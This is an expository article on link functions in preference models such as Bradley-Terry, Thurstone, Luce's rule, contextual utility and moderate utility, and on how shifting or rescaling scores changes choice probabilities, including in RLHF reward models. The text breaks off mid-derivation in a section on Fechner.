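# Link functions in preference models and what happens when rewards are shifted or rescaled

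## Scores, choices and the function that connects them

A preference model is a statistical model of how people choose between options. It gives every option a number, and a link function converts the numbers of two options into the probability that a person picks one over the other. In the late 1920s, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone applied the idea to judgements of stimuli, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo applied it to the results of chess games. Developers of large language models now use it to turn human comparisons of chatbot answers into a reward, a number that further training then increases. The form of the link function determines whether and how the predictions change if someone adds ten to every number or doubles them all.

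Suppose a language model has produced two responses to the same prompt. One hundred annotators each read both and pick the better one, and 73 pick the first. (A frequency based on 100 votes has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, but take 0.73 as the true probability P for now.) A difference-based model explains the 0.73 by giving each response a score r, also called its reward, which can be any real number, positive or negative. Only the gap between the scores matters:

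P = F(r1 - r2)

F is the link function. It increases, so a larger gap means a higher probability. The two responses' probabilities add up to one, so F(-d) = 1 - F(d) for any gap d, and equal scores give F(0) = 1/2. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the model this way, with F as the cumulative distribution function of a random variable symmetric around zero. F(d) is then the probability that the variable is at most d. Statistics texts often use "link" for the inverse function, which turns a probability back into a gap. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, use the letter F for that inverse, so the meaning of F depends on the text.

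The most common choice of F is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(-d)). With this function, a probability of 0.73 corresponds to a gap of log(73/27), or about 0.99 (all logarithms here are natural). Scores of 1 and 0, for example, give a probability of 0.73 after rounding.

A ratio-based model starts from a different kind of number. Each response has a strength v, which must be positive, and the first response's probability is its share of the total:

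P = v1/(v1 + v2)

Strengths of 73 and 27 reproduce the vote, as do 2.7 and 1. Dividing top and bottom by v2 shows that P depends only on the ratio v1/v2. (The formula is the two-option case of a rule for choosing from sets of any size, which R. Duncan Luce derived in 1959 from his choice axiom.)

A shift adds the same constant to the scores of all the options. A rescaling multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. Both operations also apply to strengths, as long as the results stay positive. A quantity is invariant to an operation if the operation leaves it unchanged. The ranking of the responses is invariant to both shifts and rescalings, because neither changes which of two scores is higher. The probability P is not invariant to both, and which operation leaves it unchanged depends on the family of model.

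Either formula can reproduce any frequency for a single pair, because both scores are free to vary. The formulas become restrictive when one set of scores has to account for many pairs. Cattelan discusses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities, two at a time, as places for a semester abroad. London beat Paris by 186 votes to 91, with 26 students undecided. Cattelan splits the undecided votes evenly and fits a difference-based model with a normal link, which gives scores of 0.982 for London, 0.561 for Paris and 0.240 for Milan, with Stockholm set to zero by convention. The difference between the London and Paris scores gives a probability of 0.66 that London is preferred, which matches the observed share. For London against Milan, both figures are 0.77. The model fits the fifteen pairs reasonably well with five free scores, but not perfectly. St. Gallen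 beat Barcelona by 144 to 134, yet Barcelona's fitted score is slightly higher (0.333 against 0.325) because it did better against Milan and Stockholm.

### Scores with noise

Why should a difference between scores turn into a probability at all, when one could simply expect the better response to win every time? Thurstone's answer was that people perceive each option's worth with error. This is the random-utility reading of a preference model. Each option has a fixed score, a random disturbance ε comes on top whenever someone judges it, and the option with the higher total wins. The first response therefore wins when

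r1 + ε1 > r2 + ε2, or equivalently ε2 - ε1 < r1 - r2.

The probability of that event is F(r1 - r2), where F is the cumulative distribution function of ε2 - ε1, the difference between the two disturbances. Choosing a link function therefore amounts to choosing the shape of the noise distribution.

The model divides the difference in scores by the noise scale s, which measures the spread of the randomness in choice, giving (r1 - r2)/s. A 73% majority can therefore come from a small gap with little noise or a large gap with a lot of noise. The noise may represent one person's day-to-day changes in judgment or stable disagreement among the hundred annotators. The formula treats both the same way, which makes the model easier to fit but harder to interpret.

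Thurstone took the disturbances to be normally distributed. The difference between two independent normal variables is again normal, so F is the normal distribution function, and the result is the Thurstone model. In units of the standard deviation of that difference, our 73 votes correspond to a gap of 0.61. The logistic link gave 0.99 for the same votes, so a gap has no size until someone has fixed the link and its unit. (In their predictions, the two fitted models usually come out very similar, as Hamilton and colleagues note.)

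A logistic F comes from disturbances with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The derivation is short, and it produces both families' formulas at once. For a Gumbel disturbance with unit spread, the probability that the first response's total lies at or below x is exp(-exp(-(x - r1))). Writing v1 = exp(r1) turns this into exp(-v1 exp(-x)). The first response wins if its total lands on some x while the second response's total lies below x. Multiplying the density of the first total at x by the probability that the second falls short of x gives

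v1 exp(-x) exp(-(v1 + v2) exp(-x)),

and the integral of this over all x is v1/(v1 + v2). Dividing top and bottom by v1 gives 1/(1 + exp(-(r1 - r2))), which is σ(r1 - r2). This is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 rediscovered what Zermelo had already used for chess. It is the difference-based model with the logistic link, and it is also the ratio formula for pairs once v = exp(r) has turned scores into strengths.

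Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why human judgements might contain Gumbel noise. The argument assumes that an overall sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, it tends towards a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is their maximum, it tends towards an extreme value distribution. The Gumbel is the most prominent of these, and it leads to the Bradley-Terry model. A count of 73 to 27 fits both accounts, and it is hard to say which better describes an annotator reading two chatbot answers.

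### From votes to a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model now plays a major role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for adjusting a language model to human preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect human comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they optimise the language model with reinforcement learning, sampling its responses and rating them with the reward model.

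The reward model is typically itself a language model with a small extra layer, which outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt together with a response. To fit it, developers feed in pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that the annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected, and minimise the average of the loss

-log σ(r_chosen - r_rejected).

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the choice the annotator actually made, so minimising it is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. If the chosen response leads by one point the loss is 0.31. Equal scores give 0.69, and if the chosen response trails by a point the loss is 1.31. Now put all hundred votes from the example into the loss. With d for the first response's lead, the total is

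-73 log σ(d) - 27 log σ(-d),

and setting its derivative to zero gives σ(d) = 0.73, so d = 0.99 again. The 27 dissenters matter here. Had all 100 annotators picked the first response, the loss on this pair would go on falling as the gap widened, without ever reaching a minimum.

In the last step, the language model being trained, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The link function, which connected scores to votes when developers fitted the reward model, is no longer used. Policy training uses the scores themselves as its signal, including anything arbitrary about them.

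### What kind of number is a reward?

Measurement theory has a vocabulary for how arbitrary a number is. Much of it goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) proposed classifying scales by the changes one can make to the numbers while the scale still serves its purpose. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) formalizes this classification and discusses a further type, the difference scale, which is important for scores that enter a model only through their differences.

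| Scale | Permitted change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | the order |
| Interval | multiply by a positive number, add any constant | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | the ratio of two differences |
| Difference | add any constant | logarithm of a length | the size of a difference |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | length | the ratio of two values |

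A road that is twice as long as another in miles is also twice as long in yards, because changing the unit multiplies both lengths by the same factor and zero length is zero in every unit. Fahrenheit and Celsius put zero at different temperatures, so the ratio of two temperatures changes with the scale. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of two days with maximum temperatures of 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the maximums are 43.3 and 37.8 degrees, a ratio of 1.15, so "10% hotter" depends on the scale as well as the weather. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If three days have temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the rises between them are 19 and 20 degrees, and the ratio of the first rise to the second is 0.95 in either scale.

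The scale type also limits which statistics make sense. By Stevens's criterion, a statistic is appropriate if it is invariant under the changes the scale permits. The item in the middle of a ranking stays there under any increasing function, so a median suits an ordinal scale. An item at the average is guaranteed to stay there only if the change is a shift, a rescaling or both. Stevens did not insist on this rule, and conceded that psychologists often got useful results from averages that violated it.

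A reward model may score one response 2.3 and another 1.3, but the scale type can't be determined from those numbers alone. Suppes and Zinnes stress that one has to know what the numbers represent and through which formula. The zero point is suspect when the numbers come from comparisons. Cattelan observes that two people can have identical preferences over a set of items even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. A score of zero therefore need not separate good responses from bad ones.

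Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful only if every permitted change to its numbers leaves its truth or falsity unchanged, though they allow in a footnote that this condition may be necessary but not sufficient. We can apply this test to a statement about rewards by checking whether shifting or rescaling the rewards changes whether it is true. For example, people say that one response scores higher than another, that it is twice as good, that a new policy has raised the average reward by half a point, or that one reward model separates good answers from bad more sharply than another.

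## Difference-based models: shifts cancel, scaling does not

Adding ten to both scores makes no difference in a difference-based model. For any constant b,

F((r1 + b) - (r2 + b)) = F(r1 - r2),

since the two b's cancel. Responses with scores of 11 and 10 get the same predicted vote as responses with scores of 1 and 0, which is 0.731 with the logistic link. The argument uses nothing about F, so it covers the Thurstone model too. It also extends beyond pairs. In the random-utility reading, a common constant raises every option's total by the same amount, so the option that came out on top still does. Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025), a set of course slides on fitting such models, lists this among the model's basic properties: only differences in utility matter. (Utility is the economists' word for a score.) The constant must be the same for every option in the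 comparison, though. Ten extra points for the first response alone would turn a gap of 1 into a gap of 11.

The converse also holds. If adding the same constant to both scores never changes the probability a pairwise rule gives, then that probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Write the probability as G(r1, r2). Subtracting r2 from both scores is a shift, so G(r1, r2) = G(r1 - r2, 0), which is a function of the gap, although not necessarily an increasing one.

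### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying both scores by a positive number c gives F(c(r1 - r2)), and the c does not cancel. The table shows the probability that the better response wins. The normal link appears twice because a gap of 1 gives a different probability under it than under the logistic link. Before scaling, a gap of 0.616 under the normal link gives the same probability as a gap of 1 under the logistic.

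| Multiplier c | Logistic link, gap 1 | Normal link, gap 1 | Normal link, gap 0.616 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.540 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.691 | 0.621 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.977 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1.00000 | 1.00000 |

With the logistic link, the odds in favour of the better response are exp(r1 - r2), so doubling the scores squares the odds. If the odds start at 2.7 to 1, doubling the scores raises them to 7.4 to 1, and multiplying the original scores by ten raises them to about 22,000 to 1.

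Real votes can rule out a rescaling of the scores, but not a shift. In Cattelan's survey of students choosing foreign universities, the fitted scores reproduced London's majorities over Paris (66%) and Milan (77%). Adding ten to all six scores would not change these predictions. Doubling the scores would keep the universities in the right order, but the model would then predict that 80% of students prefer London to Paris and 93% prefer it to Milan, which is far too many.

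As c approaches zero, so does the gap, and the probability approaches F(0) = 1/2, a coin flip. As c grows without limit, the probability approaches 1 if the first response has the higher score and 0 if it has the lower one, so the model approaches a deterministic rule that always picks the higher score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 1/2 for every c. In *Stochastically more risk averse* (2008), a study of choices between lotteries, the economist Nathaniel Wilcox uses such a multiplier. He calls it the precision parameter and its inverse the noise parameter. A person's choices express the underlying preference more reliably when precision is higher.

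### Score units and noise units

Some manuals nevertheless state that the scale of the scores is irrelevant. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the documentation for a program that fits choice models, tells its users that multiplying the utilities by a constant does not change the choice probabilities. This seems to contradict the table, but the utilities in the manual include the noise. Each of them is a total, r + ε, and

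c r1 + c ε1 > c r2 + c ε2

holds exactly when r1 + ε1 > r2 + ε2. The noise has grown along with the scores. In terms of the noise scale s,

(c r1 - c r2)/(c s) = (r1 - r2)/s.

Multiplying the scores and the noise by the same positive constant is a change of units, like converting both the length of a road and its measurement error from miles to yards. The choice probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the ratio of score differences to noise.

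The table multiplies the scores by c but keeps the noise scale s fixed. Since (c r1 - c r2)/s = (r1 - r2)/(s/c), doubling the scores at fixed noise has the same effect as halving the noise at fixed scores. The rescaled scores therefore describe different people, who see the same difference between the responses but choose more consistently.

The distinction matters when comparing two sets of fitted scores. Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same pair of responses, whose true gap is 1. Careful annotators have a noise scale of 1, and hurried annotators have a noise scale of 2, so 73% of the careful annotators and 62% of the hurried ones pick the better response. Fitting software usually sets the noise scale s to 1, as does the standard logistic loss for reward models. An analyst who fits a separate model to each group would therefore report a gap of 1 for the careful annotators and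 0.5 for the hurried ones, even though both groups value the responses identically. Choice Modelling Academy warns that estimated coefficients are not comparable across studies, because they capture preference and scale jointly and the scale is specific to the data set.

The confusion has reached the literature on language models. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of methods for training on preferences, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write the Bradley-Terry model as σ(r1 - r2) and comment that preferences depend only on reward differences, "making the reward scale-free". They don't explain the term there. If it means that the reward has no natural zero, the statement is correct, but "shift-free" would have been a better word. The unit of the reward is also a matter of convention, as long as the noise changes with it. But their formula fixes the noise, so multiplying the rewards by ten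 would turn a predicted majority of 73% into near-certainty. The survey later gives the policy that RLHF aims for, in which a response's probability contains the factor exp(r/β), where β is the KL coefficient, the weight on the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point. Doubling r at fixed β squares that factor, so the scale matters there as well.

### No pairwise rule can usefully ignore both

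No function of the two scores can stay unchanged when both scores are shifted or rescaled and still predict bigger majorities for bigger gaps between them.

Suppose a rule ignores both. Because it ignores shifts, it depends on the gap alone, so we can write it as F(r1 - r2), without assuming that F increases. Because it ignores rescalings, F(cd) = F(d) for every gap d and every positive c. Now take any positive gap d and set c = 1/d. This gives

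F(d) = F(1).

The better option wins with a fixed probability p, whether the gap in scores is 0.001 or 1,000. The worse option wins with probability 1 - p, and if the scores are equal, each wins with probability 1/2.

This is the constant-error model, in which a person recognises the better option but chooses the wrong one with a fixed probability, however obvious the choice. The probability of choosing the better option jumps from 1/2 when the scores are equal to p as soon as they differ. If we require this probability to change continuously with the scores, p must be 1/2 and every choice is a coin flip.

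The constant-error model fits the students' votes badly, because a single p can't match both London's 77% against Milan and St. Gallen's 52% or so against Barcelona.

Constant errors are more plausible when one option is obviously better. Wilcox uses them for pairs of lotteries in which one dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount of money and a better chance of reaching some. People rarely choose a dominated lottery, and difference-based models predict how rarely they do so poorly. Wilcox therefore adds a "tremble", a probability ω that a person's attention lapses and they choose at random. In dominated pairs this is the only source of error, so people choose the better lottery with probability 1 - ω/2 regardless of the gap. In all other pairs, people whose attention doesn't lapse choose according to an ordinary difference-based model.

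### Dividing by the range of outcomes

The impossibility proof assumes that the two scores are the rule's only inputs. If the rule also uses a quantity that is multiplied by the same factor as the scores, it can divide the score difference by that quantity, and the factor cancels.

Wilcox did this because difference-based models convert the size of a utility gap into a choice probability, but expected-utility theory leaves that size arbitrary. In that theory, the value of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These utilities form an interval scale, so shifting them or rescaling them by a positive factor doesn't change which lottery the theory predicts a person will prefer.

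Bob and Anne each choose between £100 for certain and an even chance of £50 or £150. Both options are worth £100 on average, so the more risk-averse person should choose the certain £100 more often. Bob's utility for z pounds is 2√z and Anne's is log(z). Both belong to a standard family of utility functions, and Anne is the more risk averse. The utility of the certain £100 exceeds the gamble's expected utility by 0.68 for Bob but only 0.14 for Anne. With the logistic link and equal noise, the model wrongly predicts that Bob chooses the certain £100 more often than Anne, 66% of the time against 54%.

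One possible repair is to give each person their own multiplier. Wilcox tested this on an experiment by John Hey in which 53 people made 500 choices each, with prizes between £0 and £150. He estimated a precision and a degree of risk aversion for each person, and found that the logarithm of precision rose almost linearly with risk aversion, with a slope of 4.24. In this experiment, a slope above 4.09 was enough to make more risk-averse people choose the safer lotteries more often, so the repair narrowly worked. But the required slope depends on the prizes, and for any fixed slope, some prizes are large enough to make the repair fail. If the same people chose among prizes of £100, £150 and £200, the slope would have to exceed log(100), or about 4.61.

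Wilcox's own solution, contextual utility, divides the gap by the range of utilities in the pair:

P = F((r1 - r2)/(s(r_max - r_min))).

Here r1 and r2 are the values of the two lotteries, and r_max and r_min are the utilities of the best and worst outcomes that either lottery can produce. A shift cancels within the numerator and within the denominator, and a rescaling cancels when one is divided by the other. In the example, Bob's gap is 0.066 of his range and Anne's is 0.131 of hers. With s = 0.1, Bob takes the safe £100 in 66% of choices and Anne in 79%. Pratt proved in 1964 that greater risk aversion places the middle of three outcomes higher within the utility range. In a choice of this type, the more risk-averse person therefore always has the higher probability of taking the safer lottery.

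The formula makes the noise scale proportional to the range. Wilcox takes the idea from experiments on perception, in which people confuse two given tones more often if the other tones they hear cover a wider range. He tested contextual utility on Hey and Chris Orme's data on choices between lotteries. It explained these choices better than difference-based models did, and its advantage was clearest in predicting choices. This result is encouraging but comes from only one data set.

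The drawback is that predicting a choice now requires knowing the range as well as the two scores. With s = 0.25, a gap of 1 yields a 73% majority if the range is 4, but 62% if the range is 8.

For lotteries, that range comes from the possible prizes. For two chatbot responses with fixed scores, the best and worst outcomes are the responses themselves, so the range equals the gap, the ratio is always 1, and the formula becomes the constant-error model. (Two certain sums of money would have the same problem, but the larger one dominates the smaller, and Wilcox uses the tremble to handle dominated pairs.) A developer could instead take the range over all the responses sampled for a prompt, but then adding one terrible response to the sample would move the predicted votes on all the other pairs towards 50%.

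### Dividing by the distance between the options

Another yardstick is how much the two options differ. In an example credited to Leonard Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony.

No difference-based model can fit this pattern. If the child is equally likely to pick the plain bicycle or the pony, the two have equal scores. The bicycle with the bell then outscores both by the same amount, so the child should choose it over the pony as often as over the plain bicycle. An annotator may face a similar choice when one answer is a copy of another with a typo corrected and a third takes a different approach.

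He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976:

P = F((r1 - r2)/D),

where D is the distance between the two options. Distance here has its mathematical meaning. It is zero only between an option and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third option is never shorter than the direct route. The larger the distance, the harder the comparison and the closer the vote to 50%. If all distances between different options equal 1, the model is the ordinary F(r1 - r2).

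He and Natenzon cite an experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo in which prison inmates in Michigan saw two rectangles at a time and had to pick the larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles. With a logistic link, 85% corresponds to a gap-to-distance ratio of 1.73 and 67% to a ratio of 0.71. The gap in area is the same in both comparisons, so the differently shaped rectangle must be about 2.4 times as far from the larger one as the similarly shaped rectangle is.

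He and Natenzon use transitivity to describe exactly how much freedom the distances add in general. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with a probability of at least 1/2. In a difference-based model, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the probability that A beats C must be at least the larger of the other two probabilities. This is strong transitivity. Moderate transitivity requires only that the probability that A beats C is greater than the smaller of the other two, or that all three are equal. Their main theorem is that a set of choice probabilities fits their model if and only if it is moderately transitive.

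Data often violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity. In one experiment that He and Natenzon cite, female túngara frogs chose between recorded male calls. They preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials and call A to call C in 84%. Strong transitivity would require them to prefer B to C in at least 84% of trials. They did so in 69%, which is still enough for moderate transitivity because it is above 63%. For contextual utility, too, Wilcox can guarantee only moderate transitivity across choices with different ranges.

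Moderate transitivity still rules out many orderings of the choice probabilities. If three options have a known ranking and their three choice probabilities all differ, those probabilities can be ordered from largest to smallest in six ways, and moderate transitivity permits four. With five options, it permits fewer than one ordering in seventeen.

However, the model needs a distance for every pair. Six universities form fifteen pairs, so there could be up to fifteen distances in addition to the scores. He and Natenzon acknowledge that choices among a finite set of options do not uniquely determine the scores, the distances and F, and that analysts have to add assumptions. An RLHF reward model using this approach would have to output something about each pair of responses, or at least enough about each response to calculate a distance.

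Moderate utility also doesn't remove the effect of scale the way contextual utility does. Doubling the scores and the distances together leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but this is again a change of units. If the distances stay fixed, doubling the scores makes choices more decisive, as it does in the ordinary model.

### Breitmoser's axioms and the behavioural evidence

Shifts and rescalings have so far been things an analyst does to numbers. They can also be claims about people. If two options both became better by the same amount, would people choose between them in the same proportions as before? Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, uses claims of this kind as axioms, and derives from them the logit model, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry model. He needs four main axioms:

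- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available.
- **Translation invariance:** adding the same amount to all utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged.
- **Presentation independence:** only an option's utility matters, and its label and position do not.
- **Context independence:** changing the utilities of other options does not affect the relative probability of two given options.

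Independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that every option has a positive weight and that its probability is its share of the total weight, as in Luce's rule. Presentation and context independence make the weight a function V of utility alone. Translation invariance then requires V(r1 + b)/V(r2 + b) = V(r1)/V(r2) for every b, so V(r + b) equals V(r) times a factor that depends only on b. Differentiating with respect to b at b = 0 gives V'(r) = λV(r) for some constant λ. The solution is V(r) = exp(λr), up to a constant factor that cancels. For two options the probability is σ(λ(r1 - r2)), with λ = 1/s. Translation invariance alone does not single out the logistic link, since the Thurstone model satisfies it too.

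Breitmoser also considers a stronger axiom, cardinality, which requires invariance to both shifts and rescalings. It is incompatible with his strict form of context independence. By the constant-error proof, if only the two utilities matter and both operations leave the probability unchanged, the better option must always win with the same odds. But under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. All three odds can be the same only if they equal 1, which would mean that people choose at random. To avoid this, Breitmoser weakens context independence so that it applies only between situations with the same range of utilities. The result is the logistic version of Wilcox's contextual utility.

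Breitmoser finds support for translation invariance in experiments where participants' income and wealth have no effect on their behaviour once researchers control for age, education and gender. If someone's circumstances outside the laboratory add a constant to all their utilities, that constant appears to cancel. For rescaling, he relies on meta-analyses of games in which people divide or entrust money, which find that behaviour does not depend on the amounts at stake. The ordinary logit model does not fit this finding well. If Bob's £50, £100 and £150 become £5,000, £10,000 and £15,000, his utilities grow tenfold, and the model predicts that he takes the safe option 99.9% of the time instead of 66%. Contextual utility predicts 66% in both cases.

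Breitmoser also cites recordings from neurons that encode the value of an option. Their baseline activity adjusts to the lowest value on offer and their peak activity to the highest, which would produce both invariances.

He considers strict context independence untenable given this evidence, and presentation independence no more tenable, because the order and labelling of options influence choices in many experiments. He thinks independence of irrelevant alternatives holds up reasonably well, though partly because experimenters tend to avoid offering near-duplicates. He concludes that contextual logit may be preferable to ordinary logit in applied work.

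The case for ignoring scale is weaker than the case for ignoring shifts. A well-known experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people become more risk averse as the stakes rise, though Breitmoser suggests that this may be an artefact of the model used to analyse it. The meta-analyses compare separate studies with different participants, and people may adapt to the stakes of a session yet still respond strongly if the stakes jump tenfold between questions. Experimenters can multiply sums of money by ten but have no comparable way to multiply the quality of two chatbot answers, so a test on annotators would have to be indirect. For example, an experimenter could check whether annotators judge the same pair less consistently when it appears among answers of more widely varying quality.

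## Ratio-based models: scaling cancels, shifts do not

In a ratio-based model, multiplying both strengths by the same number leaves the predicted vote unchanged, but adding the same number to both changes it. The best-known model of this kind is Luce's rule, P = v1/(v1 + v2), which follows from an assumption about how choices from a small set relate to choices from a larger one.

### Luce's choice axiom

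Suppose a person choosing among three responses picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Then someone removes C. Under Luce's choice axiom, which amounts to the independence of irrelevant alternatives in Breitmoser's list, the person now picks A with probability 0.50/(0.50 + 0.25) = 0.667. In general, let p_T(i) be the probability of picking option i from the full set T, and p_S(i) the probability of picking it from a smaller set S within T. The axiom is

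p_S(i) = p_T(i) / (sum of p_T(k) over all k in S).

Hamilton and colleagues explain that Luce imagined a person choosing in two stages, first narrowing T down to S and then picking from S. The probability of ending up with i is then p_S(i) times the total probability of the options in S. Luce argued that, for a simple decision, this product should not depend on S. If S is the whole of T, the product is p_T(i), so it must equal p_T(i) for every S. Dividing by the total probability of the options in S gives the axiom.

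The strength of option i is v_i = κ p_T(i), where κ is any positive constant. Then p_S(i) is v_i divided by the total strength of S, because κ cancels from the numerator and denominator. For a set of two, this is v1/(v1 + v2). In the example, κ = 4 gives A, B and C strengths of 2, 1 and 1. Multiplying all the strengths by the same positive constant is the only change that preserves all the probabilities.

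Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (2024) that data on pairs alone cannot test Luce's choice axiom, because removing an option from a pair leaves nothing to choose between. Luce's rule does require the odds for pairs to multiply, so if A beats B two times out of three and B and C tie, A must beat C two times out of three. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend this requirement to sets of any size. For example, no strengths can make A beat a fourth response D more often than B does if people choosing among A, B and C pick B more often than A.

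### Multiplying and adding

With strengths of 2 and 1, the first response wins with probability 2/3, or 0.667. With strengths of 20 and 10, it is 20/30, which is still 0.667. Any positive multiplier k cancels in the same way:

k v1/(k v1 + k v2) = v1/(v1 + v2).

Adding 10 to the original strengths gives 12 and 11, and the probability that the first response wins falls to 12/23, or 0.522. Adding 100 gives 0.502. As the added constant grows, the ratio of the strengths approaches 1 and the probability approaches 0.5. Subtraction has the opposite effect. Taking 0.9 from each strength leaves 1.1 and 0.1, and the probability rises to 0.92.

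If we subtract a full point, the second strength is zero and the second response never wins. If both strengths are zero, the rule gives 0/0 and makes no prediction. Strengths of 2 and -1 give "probabilities" of 2 and -1, which are outside the range from 0 to 1. Strengths of -1 and -2 give numbers within that range, but the option with the higher strength wins only a third of the time.

Real data contain options that nobody picked. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm leave such an option out of the total for the set in which nobody picked it, but keep its strength positive for use in other sets.

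### Translating between strengths and scores

Since r = log(v), changing the strengths also changes the scores. The table shows the common operations in terms of both, along with their effect under Luce's rule.

| Change to every strength | Corresponding change to every score | Effect on the choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| multiply by k | add log(k) | none |
| raise to the power c | multiply by c | the odds are raised to the power c |
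| add a positive constant b | replace r by log(exp(r) + b) | moves towards 1/2 |

For example, squaring the strengths 2 and 1 gives 4 and 1, for a probability of 0.8. This doubles the score gap from 0.69 to 1.39.

Adding a constant to the strengths changes each score by a different amount. Adding 10 to strengths of 2 and 1 shrinks the gap between their scores from 0.69 to 0.09. Adding 10 to strengths of 200 and 100, which start with the same gap, shrinks it only to 0.65.

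The translation covers more than Luce's rule. Let G(v1, v2) be any rule for pairs of positive strengths that is invariant to rescaling. Multiplying both strengths by 1/v2 gives

G(v1, v2) = G(v1/v2, 1).

The ratio v1/v2 equals exp(r1 - r2), where r1 and r2 are the log strengths, so if we define F(d) = G(exp(d), 1), the rule becomes F(r1 - r2). F increases if a higher first strength always raises the first option's probability. Every such ratio-based model is therefore a difference-based model in its log strengths.

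F does not have to be logistic. With the normal link applied to log strengths, strengths of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.756, compared with 0.667 under the logistic link, and multiplying both strengths by ten still leaves the probability unchanged.

### Fitted numbers and given numbers

If an analyst estimates the numbers from choices, Luce's rule and the logistic rule are the same model, with each score equal to the logarithm of a strength. Strengths of 2 and 1 give the same predictions as scores of 0.69 and 0, so no choice data could favour one rule over the other. The two invariances are also equivalent, because multiplying every strength by a positive constant adds the logarithm of that constant to every score.

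The analyst's choice between treating numbers as strengths and treating them as scores matters if the numbers exist before anyone picks an option, as with sums of money, points in a game or a measured reward. Treating them as scores gives the softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The table shows how often each rule predicts that people pick the larger of two payoffs.

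| Payoffs | Payoffs as strengths (ratio rule) | Payoffs as scores (softmax) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.667 | 0.731 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.667 | 0.99995 |
| 101 and 102 | 0.502 | 0.731 |

Both columns use the logistic link, but one uses the payoff as the score and the other uses its logarithm. Adjusting the noise scale does not make them agree. With a noise scale of 1.44, the softmax matches the ratio model's 0.667 for payoffs of 1 and 2, but it gives 0.999 for payoffs of 10 and 20, where the ratio model still gives 0.667.

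Converting payoffs from pounds to pence does not change the ratio rule's predictions, but it changes the softmax's unless the analyst also converts the noise scale. The ratio rule, however, needs a true zero. If everyone also receives £100 for taking part, the analyst has to decide whether to count it. For payoffs of £1 and £2, counting it changes the predicted probability of choosing the £2 option from 0.667 to 0.502.

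A reward model trained with the standard logistic loss outputs scores, or log strengths. Outputs of 2.3 and 1.3 therefore predict that the first option is preferred 73% of the time. Putting them directly into the ratio rule would give 64%, and that figure would change if training had added a constant to every output.

Quantities that people have to judge by eye or by hand would test the two rules better than certain sums of money, since nearly everyone takes the larger of two sums. Psychologists have studied judgements of such quantities since the nineteenth century.

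### Weber's law and Fechner's problem

In the 1840s, Ernst Weber asked people to compare pairs of weights and pairs of lines. His results suggested that the smallest increase people notice is a constant fraction of the starting amount. In *The Fechnerian Idea* (2011), Dzhafarov and Colonius write Weber's law as

a'/a = 1 + C,

where a' is the stimulus just noticeably greater than a, and C is a constant. "Just noticeable" is a matter of convention. The experimenter picks a probability p between 1/2 and 1, and a' is the stimulus that people judge greater than a with probability p.

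Suppose people judge 102 grams heavier than 100 grams in 75% of trials. Weber's law then predicts 75% for 204 against 200 grams, and less for 202 against 200. A difference-based rule with grams as scores would predict 75% for 202 against 200. If Weber's law holds for every p, the probability depends only on the ratio of the two weights and so, by the proof above, is a function of the difference in their logarithms. This claim about people could be false, because the weights are measured on a balance and the analyst can't adjust them to fit the judgments.

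Gustav Fechner, who published *Elemente der Psychophysik* in 1860, wanted a scale for sensations. Psychologists now use "Fechner's problem" to mean assigning numbers to stimuli so that if people tell two pairs apart equally often, the numbers in each pair are equally far apart. If Weber's law holds, the logarithm of the physical quantity solves it.

Fechner also arrived at a logarithm. In the usual account, he combined Weber's law with the postulate that all just noticeable differences feel equally large. Dzhafarov and Colonius dispute this. They point to a forgotten derivation in the *Elemente* that uses no just noticeable differences at all. Fechner assumed that the perceived dissimilarity of two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and that dissimilarities add up along the scale. For stimuli a, b and c in increasing order, this means

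F(b/a) + F(c/b) = F(c/a).

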